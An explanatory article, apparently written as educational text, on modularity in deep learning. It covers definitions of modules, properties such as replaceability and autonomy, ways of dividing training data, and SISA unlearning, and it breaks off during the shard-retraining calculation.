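# Modularity as a design principle for deep learning: dividing data, tasks and networks into parts

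## What counts as a module in a dataset, an objective or a network

A thing is modular if people can break it down into parts, and each part is a module. Biologists, mathematicians, engineers and programmers all use the word. In deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, a designer might sort the training data into groups, split the task into smaller tasks, or build the network from components that do separate work. Engineers hope to repair or replace one part without changing the rest, and to reuse parts in other systems. Some also hope to save data or computation.

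In *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) surveyed research on modularity in data, tasks and models, and found no agreed definition of the term, in deep learning or outside it. They quote Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman, who compared modularity in neural networks to artistic beauty because everyone agrees that it matters, yet "nobody can say exactly what it means".

### Samples, parameters and the loss

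A data sample is a single example, such as a photograph, a sentence or one house in a table of house sales. A feature is one measured property of a sample, such as the floor area of the house. A dataset is a table of numbers with a row for each sample and a column for each feature.

A neural network is a function that takes the features of a sample and returns an answer, here a predicted sale price. Its answers depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. The network computes its answer through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter (a weight), adds the products and one more parameter (a bias), and commonly replaces a negative total with zero. The results are the inputs of the next layer.

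The loss function, or objective function, defines the task by measuring how bad the answers are. For house prices, it might be the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and real prices. Sun and Guyon extend the idea to tasks without a neat formula, such as buying a cup of tea, where the objective returns a penalty if the buyer comes back without tea and a bonus otherwise. Objectives are separate from datasets, since the same table of houses can be used to predict price from age or age from price.

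Training usually means gradient descent. It starts from random parameters, computes the loss *F*, and works out for every parameter θ the slope ∂*F*/∂θ, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Then each parameter takes a small step against its slope:

θ_new = θ − η · ∂*F*/∂θ

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. With a slope of 6 and a learning rate of 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.06. This update is repeated many thousands of times. Each parameter changes in response to the current values of all the others, which is one reason the parts of a trained network tend to depend on one another. A monolithic network is one that engineers train and use as one piece, with no explicit separation of its parameters.

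### Atomic elements, subsets and compositions

Sun and Guyon define an entity as modular if it can be divided into sub-entities, which they call modules. The same definition applies to each module in turn, down to the atomic elements, which the analyst does not divide further. If an entity *D* is discrete, meaning that it consists of separate items, then *D* is the set of its atomic elements and a module *M* is a subset of it, *M* ⊆ *D*. Datasets and networks are discrete because computers store both as finite lists of numbers.

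Sun and Guyon choose a single stored number as the smallest unit, or atomic element: one entry of one sample in a dataset, or one parameter in a network. They reject the more obvious choices, one sample and one neuron, because engineers also divide datasets by feature, cut images into patches, and switch off single parameters inside a neuron.

Because these atoms are so small, most subsets of them are meaningless. Sun and Guyon therefore add a relation *R* among the atoms. For data, *R* records which numbers belong together in a sample, and for a network, it records where each parameter enters the computation. A subset that breaks *R* is not a valid module. They call a set with such relations a "system".

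The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon made much the same points six decades earlier in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He defined a hierarchy as a partitioning together with the relations among the parts, and remarked that where the partitioning stops is somewhat arbitrary. For some purposes, astronomers may treat a whole star as elementary, while one biologist may treat the cell as elementary and another a protein molecule.

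Tasks need a different formula because an objective is a function, usually over a continuous range of possible answers, and has no stored list of smallest pieces from which to pick a subset. Sun and Guyon call a task decomposable if its objective *F* is a composition of functions *f*₁, *f*₂, …, in which some functions take the results of others as input.

### One small example, divided in several ways

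A table that describes six houses by four features (floor area, number of rooms, age and distance from the city centre) holds 24 numbers. *D* is the set of all 24, and the sale prices are in a separate list. Splitting the table by rows, into houses 1 to 3 and houses 4 to 6, gives two modules of 12 numbers. Splitting it by columns can also give two modules of 12, one with area and rooms for every house and the other with age and distance. Splitting it both ways gives four modules of 6.

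The area of house 1, the age of house 2, the room count of house 4, the distance of house 5 and the area of house 6 form a subset of *D*, but they have no clear use together. One way to make *R* precise is to require that a module be a complete smaller table, with every chosen feature present for every chosen house. These five numbers fail because they come from five houses and cover all four features, so a complete table would need 20 entries. The requirement excludes almost all of the 16,777,215 non-empty subsets of *D*, leaving (2⁶ − 1) × (2⁴ − 1) = 945 valid modules.

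A small network for the same houses has four inputs, a first layer of three neurons, and a second layer of one neuron that outputs the price. The first layer has 12 weights and 3 biases, and the second has 3 weights and 1 bias, so *D* has 19 elements. Dividing the network by layer gives modules of 15 and 4 parameters.

A parameter mask can select a module that spans several layers. It assigns a zero or a one to each parameter; those with a one form the module, and the rest drop out of the computation. For example, a "size" mask could keep the path from area and rooms through neuron 1 to the price. This module has 5 parameters: two weights and a bias in the first layer, one weight in the second, and the final bias. A "situation" mask could keep the path from age and distance through neurons 2 and 3, which has 9 parameters. Both modules include the final bias. Neither includes the six weights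 that connect area and rooms to neurons 2 and 3, or age and distance to neuron 1. *R* again excludes some masks, such as one that keeps only one weight into neuron 1 and one weight out of neuron 2, because it leaves no path from the features to the price.

For the objective, suppose the predictions miss the real prices by 2, −1, 3, 1, −2 and 1 (in thousands of euros). The sum of squares is *F* = 20. We can split it into two parts, 14 for houses 1 to 3 and 6 for houses 4 to 6, and join them by addition. We can also split it into a chain of three steps, which subtract the real prices from the predictions, square each difference and add the squares. We can compute the parts of the sum in parallel, but each step of the chain needs the result of the previous one.

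Modules often contain smaller modules. In a neural network, parameters make up neurons, neurons make up layers, and layers make up the network, which may itself be part of a larger system of networks. Sun and Guyon describe this nesting as common but not essential to modularity.

At any one level, a division may be hard, with each element in exactly one module, or overlapping. The cut by layer is hard, while the two masks overlap. Sun and Guyon call overlapping divisions "soft", which can be confusing because researchers who write about routers (components that decide which modules process an input) use "soft" for a router that runs all modules at once with different weightings. Modules can also be alike or unlike. The two groups of three houses are alike, and one procedure can process both. The size columns and the situation columns are unlike, as are the two layers.

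### How much the definition rules out

The definition alone rules out almost nothing. Any set with two elements has parts. Any objective *F* can be split, because it equals *F* composed with the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. A less trivial split doubles every prediction first and then uses an objective that halves it before applying *F*. The relation *R* narrows the definition little, because it disqualifies subsets and not whole entities. For example, a table of random digits has the same 945 valid modules as the table of houses. A monolithic network also meets the definition, because it has layers.

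Sun and Guyon write that all modern neural networks are modular to some extent, and they cite the management scholar Melissa Schilling for the general point. In *Toward a General Modular Systems Theory*, Schilling treats modularity as a continuum, the degree to which a system's components can be separated and recombined. Almost every system is modular to some degree, because very few have components that can't be separated at all.

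They answer the objection by arguing that authors in different fields add different requirements to the definition, such as that modules be replaceable, reusable, autonomous or specialised. Each author keeps one or two of these properties and drops the others, but all the properties presuppose divisibility, the "greatest common definition" of modularity.

This broad usage is reasonable as vocabulary, and it lets one survey describe image patches and mixtures of networks in the same terms, but it is little help in judging a design. Calling a network modular is almost uninformative until the author names the atomic elements and the further property, and a claim that the network has one such property is not evidence that it has another.

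### Strong links inside, weak links between

Under an older, stricter family of definitions, modularity is a matter of degree and depends on how strongly the parts are linked. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

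Simon put the rates of heat flow between cubicles into a matrix, where entry *r*ᵢⱼ is the flow from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. If cubicles in the same room are listed together, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Simon called a system with such a matrix "nearly decomposable". In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so once temperatures within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

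Simon called the nearly decomposable systems that meet this definition "vanishingly few" among all those thinkable, and fewer still as ε shrinks, though he thought them far from rare in nature. To explain why nature should favour them, he told a parable about two watchmakers who build watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by the phone. Tempus's half-built watch falls to pieces at every interruption. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins those by tens, so he loses only the subassembly he is working on. With a 1 in 100 chance of interruption per part, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora. (His estimate compares only the work lost; counting every step gives roughly 2,000, which still supports his point.) However, the parable concerns systems built up piece by piece. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters of a network together,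 so there is no reason to expect it to produce subassemblies like Hora's unless the training is designed to encourage them.

Simon's matrix carries over to networks fairly directly. *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025) describes perfect modular structure as a block-diagonal weight matrix: the blocks hold the connections inside each group of neurons, and few entries lie outside them. Suppose the first layer of the house-price network came out of training with these weights:

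| | Floor area | Rooms | Age | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.50 | 0.90 |

The six small entries are exactly the weights that neither mask kept. With ε = 0.05, the layer looks nearly decomposable into a size module and a situation module, and a numerical measure of modularity would quantify how close it is. But the weights can be meaningfully compared only after the features are on a common scale, because a small weight on a large input can have a large effect. If the area is 150 square metres, the weight of 0.02 contributes 3.0 to neuron 2, while four rooms at a weight of 0.70 contribute only 2.8 to neuron 1.

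The economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark brought the same idea into the study of industrial design. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) defines modularising a product as splitting up the elements of its design and assigning them to modules according to a formal plan. They say the purposes are to make complexity manageable, let people work in parallel, and leave room for an uncertain future. *Where do transactions come from?* (Baldwin, 2007) describes production as a network of tasks that pass material, energy and information to one another. Transfers inside a module are dense and complex. Module boundaries are the "thin crossing points", where little is transferred and it costs little to define and count what is. In the house-price network, the thin crossing point between size and situation would be the final sum, to which each module contributes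 a single number.

Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, takes over the definition by strong and weak links and credits it partly to Baldwin and Clark. From their work Salatiello also takes a list of six things that a modular design lets people do: split a system into modules, substitute one module for another, add modules, leave modules out, invert (which Salatiello explains as making better design rules that use existing modules more efficiently), and port a module to a new system. Yet Salatiello's formal definition drops the links. It counts a model *f* as modular if it can be rewritten as

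*f*(*x*) = φ(*m*₁(*x*), *m*₂(*x*), …, *m*_M(*x*))

where the *m*ᵢ are modules and φ combines their outputs. Any *f* satisfies this with one module, *m*₁ = *f*, and a φ that passes its input through. The formula is as permissive as Sun and Guyon's, and all the excluding happens in the sentence about strong and weak links.

How strongly parts are linked also depends on which elements are treated as atomic. Suppose one task reads the sum of two neurons' outputs and another reads the difference. With outputs of 5 and 1, the sum is 6 and the difference is 4. Switching off either neuron disrupts both tasks. However, changing the outputs to 2 and −2 makes the sum 0 and leaves the difference at 4, so the tasks are perfectly separable along directions that mix the neurons. One or more such directions define a subspace, which is not a subset of the neurons or of the stored parameters.

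Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found trained networks whose modules do not line up with individual neurons. They studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, trained on 11 small cognitive tasks. For two tasks with nothing in common, they looked for a pair of modules, one for each task, such that removing either module harmed only its own task. They then scored how cleanly the removals separated the tasks. In networks whose neurons apply the smooth, saturating function tanh, modules made of whole neurons scored 0.00, or 0.08 after a search for a better assignment of neurons. Modules found by rotating the axes scored 0.37, and those found by a more general linear change of axes scored 0.47. In otherwise similar networks that used the function softplus instead, modules made of whole neurons already scored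 0.59.

A search over rotations has more freedom than a search over neurons, and that freedom alone could explain some of the gain, but Saha and colleagues tested the removals on data held out from the search. Their result is a problem for the formula *M* ⊆ *D* if *D* is the set of stored numbers, because the formula then excludes modules that exist in a valid causal sense. It can include them only if *D* may consist of coordinates that the analyst computes from the network's activity.

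### Hidden design decisions

The computer scientist David Parnas approached the question from programming, and for him the links that matter are between the people who write the modules. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways to divide a small program. The program reads lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by moving words from the front to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

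The conventional division follows the flowchart, with one module each for input, shifting, alphabetising, output and control. Parnas instead listed the decisions likely to change and hid each one in its own module. His design adds a line-storage module, and the other modules can access the text only by calling its functions. He then went through five plausible changes and asked which modules a programmer would have to rewrite.

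| Decision that changes | Division by processing steps | Division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One module | One module |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a memory word | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of storing them | Shifting, alphabetising, output | Shifting |
| Alphabetising once, in advance | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetising |

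The two versions might be identical once assembled into running code. They differ in how the work is divided and in their interfaces, meaning what passes between modules and the conventions that both sides must follow. Inspecting a set of atomic elements could not reveal this difference, because the set may be the same in both cases.

The evidence is slight. Parnas's program is one that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and Parnas calls it a subjective judgement that the hidden-decision version is easier to understand. Parnas also acknowledges that constant calls between modules slow the program down unless special tools remove them. Still, the idea became a large part of what engineers mean by modular design. *Modularity* (Nottingham, 2024) quotes a similar passage from Baldwin and Clark's *Design Rules*, in which designers isolate an element of a system that has become too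 complex behind an abstraction with a simple interface.

Parnas also distinguishes good division from hierarchy. Simon uses "hierarchy" to mean parts within parts, but Parnas uses it to mean an ordering of programs by which ones use which others, with no circular dependencies. A system can be hierarchical in Parnas's sense and still expose every important decision in its interfaces.

The layers of a neural network are poor modules by Parnas's standard because they are steps in the processing, and he advises against dividing a system that way. In the house-price network, the second layer's four parameters work with only one ordering of the first layer's neurons. If we swap neurons 1 and 3, the second layer applies the wrong weights, even though the first layer still computes the same three numbers.

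The size and situation modules come closer, because each passes on only a contribution to the price, but no convention fixes how the price is split between them. Adding 10 to every size contribution and subtracting 10 from every situation contribution leaves the predicted prices and the loss unchanged, so training doesn't favor either split. If two engineers each trained the whole network, they could get equally good predictions but find every price off by 10 after swapping their size modules.

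## Replaceability, reusability, autonomy and specialisation as separate requirements

Although the two engineers cannot swap their size modules, each has built a network in which one part handles size and another handles situation. This specialisation is enough to show how much of a price comes from floor area, but an improved size module from one engineer would still not work in the other's network. A designer therefore has to decide first which property the system needs, because the choice affects how to train and test the parts.

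Sun and Guyon list five properties that authors associate with modularity: replaceability, reusability, combinability, autonomy and functional specialisation. A designer can turn each into a pass-or-fail requirement by adding a performance measure and a tolerance, such as "the average price error may rise by at most 1,000 euros".

### Five tests

A module is replaceable if engineers can swap in another version, change nothing else, and stay within the tolerance. They also have to say which versions count, because almost any module passes if the only substitute is a copy with slightly rounded weights, while far fewer pass if another team trained the substitute from scratch.

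In practice, replaceability is useful for repair and upgrading. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* treats the right to swap a module as a financial option, since designers can replace the module if they have a better one and keep it if they don't. Suppose two redesigned modules are each equally likely to turn out 2 points better or 2 points worse, independently of each other. A designer who must accept or reject both together gains 4 points a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. A designer who can decide on each module separately gains an average of 1 from each, or 2 in total.

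Reusability requires a module to work, with its parameters unchanged, in a system or task other than its original one. This reduces the training needed for transfer. For example, engineers often freeze a large pretrained model and train only a new last layer for each task. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, use "reuse" more narrowly, for a network that applies the same weights wherever the same operation recurs.

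Modules are combinable if they work together in arrangements that never occurred in training. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Guaraní, a South American language that lacks annotated data for dependency parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend on which). Without that data, engineers can't train a Guaraní parser directly, but they can train one module for the language and another for parsing, then run them together.

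Autonomy needs to be tested both in use and in training. A module is autonomous in use if its output for a given input stays the same when other modules are changed or removed. It is autonomous in training if its final parameters do not depend on the other modules. Autonomy in training allows parallel development, which is often the only option for large systems. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists the obstacles to training everything together: a cloud provider may own one of the models, another may need an update every few hours, and some, such as decision trees, are not differentiable and so cannot be trained by gradient descent.

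A module is specialised if removing it damages one part of the work and leaves the rest intact, and no other module does that part. Specialisation aids interpretability because engineers can trace a fault to the module responsible. In self-driving cars, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), separate components make failures easier to analyse, while a single network trained from camera to steering adapts better to unstructured situations. However, Rossigneux (2026) warns in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that modules with separate parameters need not acquire meaningful roles. Even when a module has a distinct role, people may be unable to describe what it does.

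Specialisation can also reduce the computing resources a model needs, since a router can skip the modules that are irrelevant to an input. The savings depend on what the modules specialise in. A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by running only a few of its sub-networks, or experts, on each token (a word or piece of a word). But *EMO* (2026) points out that different tokens in the same text activate different experts, so a whole task uses most or all of them. An operator who needs the model for only one task therefore still has to keep all of it in memory.

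### The interface example

A simple example shows why the engineers' swap fails. Suppose a system adds the outputs of two modules, A and B, and the right answer for a certain input is 7. In one copy of the system, A outputs 3 and B outputs 4. In a second copy, trained from different random parameters, A outputs 13 and B outputs −6, which also add up to 7. Combining A from the first copy with B from the second gives 3 + (−6) = −3, and the opposite combination gives 13 + 4 = 17.

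No test of the two complete systems could have revealed the problem, because a constant can move from one module to the other without changing the total, as in the house-price network. The random starting point determines where the constant ends up. If A and B read separate features that vary freely, two equally accurate copies can differ only in this constant, and one extra rule removes the difference. For example, the engineers might agree that A must output 3 for a particular reference house. The owner of the second copy then subtracts 10 from A's output, adds 10 to B's, and can trade parts with anyone who follows the rule.

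Modules that pass on many numbers leave much more undecided. Suppose A outputs a list *h* of *d* numbers and B multiplies it by a matrix *W*. For any invertible matrix *Q*,

(*WQ*⁻¹)(*Qh*) = *Wh*

so a copy in which A outputs *Qh* and B uses *WQ*⁻¹ gives exactly the same answers. *Q* has *d*² entries. At *d* = 768, a common width for a layer in a language model, that is 589,824 numbers that the loss does nothing to settle.

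An interface therefore has to fix the meaning of what passes between modules as well as its size. *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) expresses this as two obligations. For every state *s* that a message can convey, the interface defines a set *Z*ₛ of valid messages. The sending module must produce a message from *Z*ₛ for every permitted input in state *s*. The receiving module must give the right answer for every message in *Z*ₛ, whatever other permitted input arrives with it. If both modules meet their obligations, they work together even if their makers don't know of each other.

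This is a demanding standard, and experiments can only sample from the sets. A successful swap is good evidence about the modules and messages tested, but weaker evidence about new modules. A shared convention can still have a large effect. Bagheri trained eight small networks that all solved a retrieval task perfectly. After swaps of their intermediate outputs, the four that had also learned a common meaning for those outputs gave the right answer every time, while the four trained on the task alone did so 35.65% of the time.

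### Passing one test and failing another

An ensemble is a group of models that perform the same task and whose answers are averaged. Suppose engineers train five networks separately to predict house prices. Each network outputs a price in euros, so the task fixes their interface. The engineers can replace a network, reuse it in another ensemble or average any three of the five. Each network also computes its price without the others. But none is specialised, because they all do the same work.

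Conversely, stages of a chain trained together can be specialised without being easily replaceable. *End-to-end optimisation of HEP triggers* (2026) concerns triggers, the systems that select in real time which particle collisions a detector should record. Its chain of algorithms begins with quantisation (rounding the signals to a limited set of values), then removes noise and ends with calibration. One version trains the algorithms in order, each on its own loss and with the earlier ones frozen. The other trains them all at once on a single measure of physics performance. In the second version the stages still have different jobs, but each stage's parameters are fitted to the other stages it was trained with. If an engineer retrains the noise-removal stage elsewhere, the old calibration stage may not suit it.

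A frozen encoder is often highly reusable but hard to replace. Search engines use one to turn each document into a list of numbers, which they store and compare with the numbers for each query. Other teams can build on the same stored lists, but each such use makes the encoder harder to replace, because a new encoder assigns different numbers to the same text. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, found that every strategy for retiring the old lists ends with re-encoding every document. They also tried translating the new model's queries into the old numbers. In one typical upgrade, a translator had to keep 94.7% of the new model's search quality to match the old model, but the best of the five kinds they tried kept 64%.

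Retraining everything that depends on the encoder doesn't always solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues describe an image model whose features separate cats from dogs, and a second model that uses those features to tell dog breeds apart. An update could improve the first model at its own job by giving all dogs similar features, which would ruin the second model even after retraining. A test of replaceability therefore has to measure the whole system, since a module's own score can rise while the system gets worse. When that happens, the calculation about redesigned modules no longer holds.

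A module can also be replaceable without being autonomous in use. Many systems for reading text in photographs have one network that finds the words and another that reads them. The second network takes a cropped image and returns a string, so it is easy to replace, but its output depends on which part of the photograph the first network selects. A module that corrects the quirks of one camera might be just as easy to replace but have no use elsewhere.

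Reusable modules also can't always be combined. Engineers often teach a frozen language model something new with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. One adapter might add the fact that a certain painter studied under Mara, and another that Mara was born in Oslo. Each can work alone. But *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness* (2025) argues that a model given the sum of such adapters, or another linear combination of them, should not be expected to answer where the painter's teacher was born.

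Combinability comes closest to implying another property, reusability, since a new arrangement of modules is arguably a new system that reuses old ones. But it doesn't imply replaceability. Modules from one training run may share a convention specific to that run, so that they work together in any order but fail when combined with a module from a different run.

Experiments support some of these distinctions. Csordás and colleagues found that typical networks specialise but do not reuse their weights for repeated operations. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) tested modules cut from trained networks. Accuracy fell by 2.38% in the reuse tests and by 7.16% in the replacement tests, although translation scores rose in both.

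### Autonomy in use without autonomy in training

The text reader can have autonomy in training if its makers train it on words that people have cropped by hand, even though it depends on the word finder in use. Jointly trained ensembles have the reverse combination. With *M* members, predictions *f*ⱼ, a target *y* and a loss *L*, engineers can minimise either of two quantities:

independent: (1/*M*) Σ *L*(*f*ⱼ, *y*)

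joint: *L*((1/*M*) Σ *f*ⱼ, *y*)

The joint loss has the advantage of scoring the average, which is the ensemble's output, but it does not favour members that are accurate individually over members whose large errors cancel. Suppose the target is 7 and the loss is the squared error. Two members that predict 6 and 8 have a joint loss of 0 and an independent loss of 1. Two that predict 107 and −93 also have a joint loss of 0, but their independent loss is 10,000. The same problem arose in the interface example, which used a sum instead of an average.

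In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found that jointly trained members diverge in this way, with errors that cancel in the average. Each member still computes its prediction without input from the others. However, when the researchers dropped random members, the error rose sharply in jointly trained ensembles and barely changed in most others. The cancellation also carried over poorly to new data. On ImageNet, a large image-classification test, an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% accuracy when trained independently and 62.74% when trained jointly. Independent training gave better results for all eight types of network compared.

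Autonomy is always relative to particular other modules. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), a language model for organisations that do not want to share their data, each data owner separately trains an expert against the same frozen public model, which makes the experts compatible. The experts are autonomous from each other but not from the public model, and replacing that model would raise the same difficulty as replacing any other widely used encoder.

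### What the properties cost

Autonomous modules duplicate parameters. Suppose five tasks each need 1 million parameters of their own and could share another 10 million. One network with a shared part needs 15 million parameters, while five autonomous modules need 55 million. Specialisation avoids duplicated work but leaves no backup. An ensemble can still work after losing a member, but a text-reading system that loses its only module for finding words can't read anything.

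Training parts separately also gives up joint optimisation. A search over all the parameters at once includes every solution that separate training could reach, so its best possible training loss can't be higher. This can matter a lot in a chain, where a later stage may be able to compensate for an earlier one. The ensembles show that this advantage may not carry over to new data, and joint training can also suffer when different kinds of data require conflicting changes to shared parameters. In a small experiment, *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) found that separately trained experts with a router handled a mixture of code and ordinary language better than a single model trained on both. It also cautions that a modular model is not guaranteed to beat one retrained on all the data.

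Replaceability and combinability depend on interfaces that stay fixed, so early decisions about an interface persist. Parnas describes a design error of this kind in his own text-shifting program. The interface specified the order in which one module listed the shifted lines, although other modules needed only to find every line once and trace it to its original. This ruled out a version that produced the lines in alphabetical order and so needed no separate sorting step. Designers of learned systems are probably more tempted to specify too much, because a tightly specified output is easier to train against, but every extra requirement may exclude a better module later.

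### Choosing properties to suit the goal

| Design goal | Properties the system needs | Properties it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Repair or upgrade one part | Replaceability; specialisation helps to locate the fault | Reusability |
| Transfer a part to a new task | Reusability | Replaceability |
| Handle new combinations of known skills | Combinability and specialisation | Replaceability by outside modules |
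| Let teams develop parts in parallel | Autonomy in training, with an interface agreed in advance | Specialisation |
| Remove a data owner's contribution on request | Autonomy of the remaining modules, in use and in training | Replaceability |
| Lower the running cost | Specialisation, and autonomy in use from the modules that the router skips | Autonomy in training |
| Understand what each part does | Specialisation in something people can name | Reusability and replaceability |
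| Keep working when a part fails | Autonomy in use, with several modules able to do the same job | Specialisation |

The last two goals pull against each other, and no general rule settles how much of one to give up for the other.

"Modularity" often means only one or two of these properties, largely because most authors pursue only one or two of the corresponding goals. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses the word for functional specialisation in trained networks. In *EMO*, a modular model is one whose groups of experts work alone and also combine into a strong general model. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) covers reuse and replacement, on the condition that the modules take inputs of the same size. Usage is also narrow because each property needs its own experiment. Switching a module off can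 reveal specialisation, but engineers who plan to exchange parts between systems should look for a swap experiment, since only that can establish replaceability.

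## Dividing the training data

Swapping a module requires at least two versions of it, and a common way to get separate modules is to train each on different data. Designers also divide data for other reasons, such as making one person's records easy to delete or controlling how much of each kind of text a single model is trained on.

### Groups already in the data and groups a practitioner makes

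Sun and Guyon call a group intrinsic if it is already in the dataset the practitioner receives, and imposed if the practitioner introduces it. The practitioner is the person who analyses the data, not the people who collected it.

Class labels define the most familiar intrinsic groups. Classes with related meanings form super-classes. In Omniglot, a collection of character images, each script is a super-class and each character is a class. Metadata, such as the date and place of a photograph, also defines groups. Samples may form unlabelled clusters, for example because a few hidden processes generated them. In a dataset with several modalities, or kinds of signal, each modality is a group. One such dataset has thermal images, ordinary images and sound recordings of the same speakers.

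Imposed groups are more varied:

| Group | What the practitioner does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch | Draws a small random set of samples for each parameter update | Reduce the memory that training needs |
| Curriculum | Arranges the mini-batches from easy to hard | Present simple samples first |
| Few-shot episode | Draws *N* classes and *K* examples of each | Test learning from few examples |
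| Augmented copies | Rotates, shifts or otherwise alters one sample | Obtain more training data |
| Shard | Puts every sample into one of several separate sets | Train a model on each set |
| Feature partition | Splits the columns of the table | Process each set of features with its own model |
| Image patch | Cuts each image into small pieces | Process the pieces in parallel |

The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. A category invented by the person who collected the data is intrinsic for anyone who downloads it later, but the definition is unclear when the same person collects and uses the data. Sun and Guyon also count clusters as intrinsic, although the practitioner chooses how to represent the samples and how many clusters to look for. The usual algorithm, *k*-means, assigns each sample to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats. It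 returns *k* groups even when the points are spread uniformly at random. *GEM* (2026) combines both kinds. It finds clusters in web text, uses a language model to name them, and trains a fast classifier to sort the rest of the corpus into the named groups.

According to Sun and Guyon, von Luxburg and colleagues argue that no clustering algorithm is best in every field and that a clustering should always be studied in the context of its use. The six houses from the earlier example could be grouped by age to predict repair costs, or by owner if owners may later withdraw their data, and neither grouping is the true one. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same view of "domains", the usual word for groups of training text. It describes a domain as one cell in a partition of the corpus, "not an intrinsic attribute of a data point".

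### What to group by

A designer can group text by labels that people assign, such as source or topic. The designer can also group it by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. A third option is to group samples whose gradients would move the parameters in similar directions.

Labels are easy to inspect, but they may not group together the samples that affect the network in similar ways. Two sources with different names can have much the same effect on training, while a single web crawl contains many topics and levels of quality. Embeddings avoid human categories but still come from a different model. Gradients come from the target model, or one built like it, but using them requires computing and storing a gradient for every sample.

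Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *R&B*, compared human categories with clusters of embeddings on four datasets of instructions and reasoning problems. They weighted all groups equally and trained a model with each grouping. The clusters often produced significantly better models. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers clustered samples by several features. Loss trajectories, which record how a model's loss on each sample changes during training, worked best and were clearly better than embeddings.

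Both results favour similarity measured by a model, but *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* finds no definition generally preferable. It also points out that later tuning cannot recover a distinction lost in the partition. If astronomy and astrology are in the same group, they share a weight, so the model cannot get more of one without more of the other.

### How many groups

Ge and colleagues found that on three of their four datasets, the loss fell as the number of clusters grew, then rose again. The best number varied widely between datasets. On three of the four, the loss also tracked the silhouette score, which measures how much closer samples are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. A designer may therefore be able to use this score to narrow down the number of clusters before training.

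Dividing data finely leaves some groups too small to learn from or measure. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) repeated its experiments with 15 categories of text instead of 7. The main findings held, but according to the paper, many categories in a fine division have tiny shares of the data, which makes their effect hard to estimate.

Training may also repeat the text in small groups many times. Suppose three groups hold 90, 9 and 1 billion tokens, and a model trains on 30 billion tokens divided equally among them. It reads the smallest group ten times and only a ninth of the largest. *TANDEM* (2026) warns that equal weights can overfit small domains and underfit large ones in this way. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that up to four passes over the same text do negligible harm, and it limits repetition when choosing the weights. In the example above, a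 limit of four passes would let the smallest group supply at most 4 billion tokens.

### Hard or overlapping groups, one model or several

Groups that don't overlap are easier to manage because each sample counts once, but documents often belong in more than one group. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) gave each web page a single topic, but suggest that multiple labels could better handle pages that cover several.

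The effect of overlap between groups depends on how many models the designer trains. If the designer trains one model on all the groups, a sample in two groups appears more often in training. If each group has its own model, the sample influences two models, which may help groups with little data but makes the sample harder to remove.

Separate models for each group of data can be trained independently, as in FlexOlmo, but each learns from less data. A single model learns from all the data, and the groups are used to set the proportions of the training mix or to guide training, as document boundaries do in EMO.

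### Random shards for deleting data

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased. A company can comply by retraining its model from scratch without the data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that takes less computation in *Machine Unlearning*, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training.

The company divides the data at random into shards and trains one model independently on each. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices and saves the model's parameters before adding each new slice. The models answer new inputs by majority vote. To delete a sample, the company retrains only the model for that sample's shard, starting from the parameters it saved just before adding the sample's slice. The deletion is exact, meaning that the resulting models come from the same distribution as if the sample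 had never been in the data.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires a twentieth of the full training. The saving shrinks if the company collects requests and handles them together. The chance that ten random deletions all miss a given shard is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8

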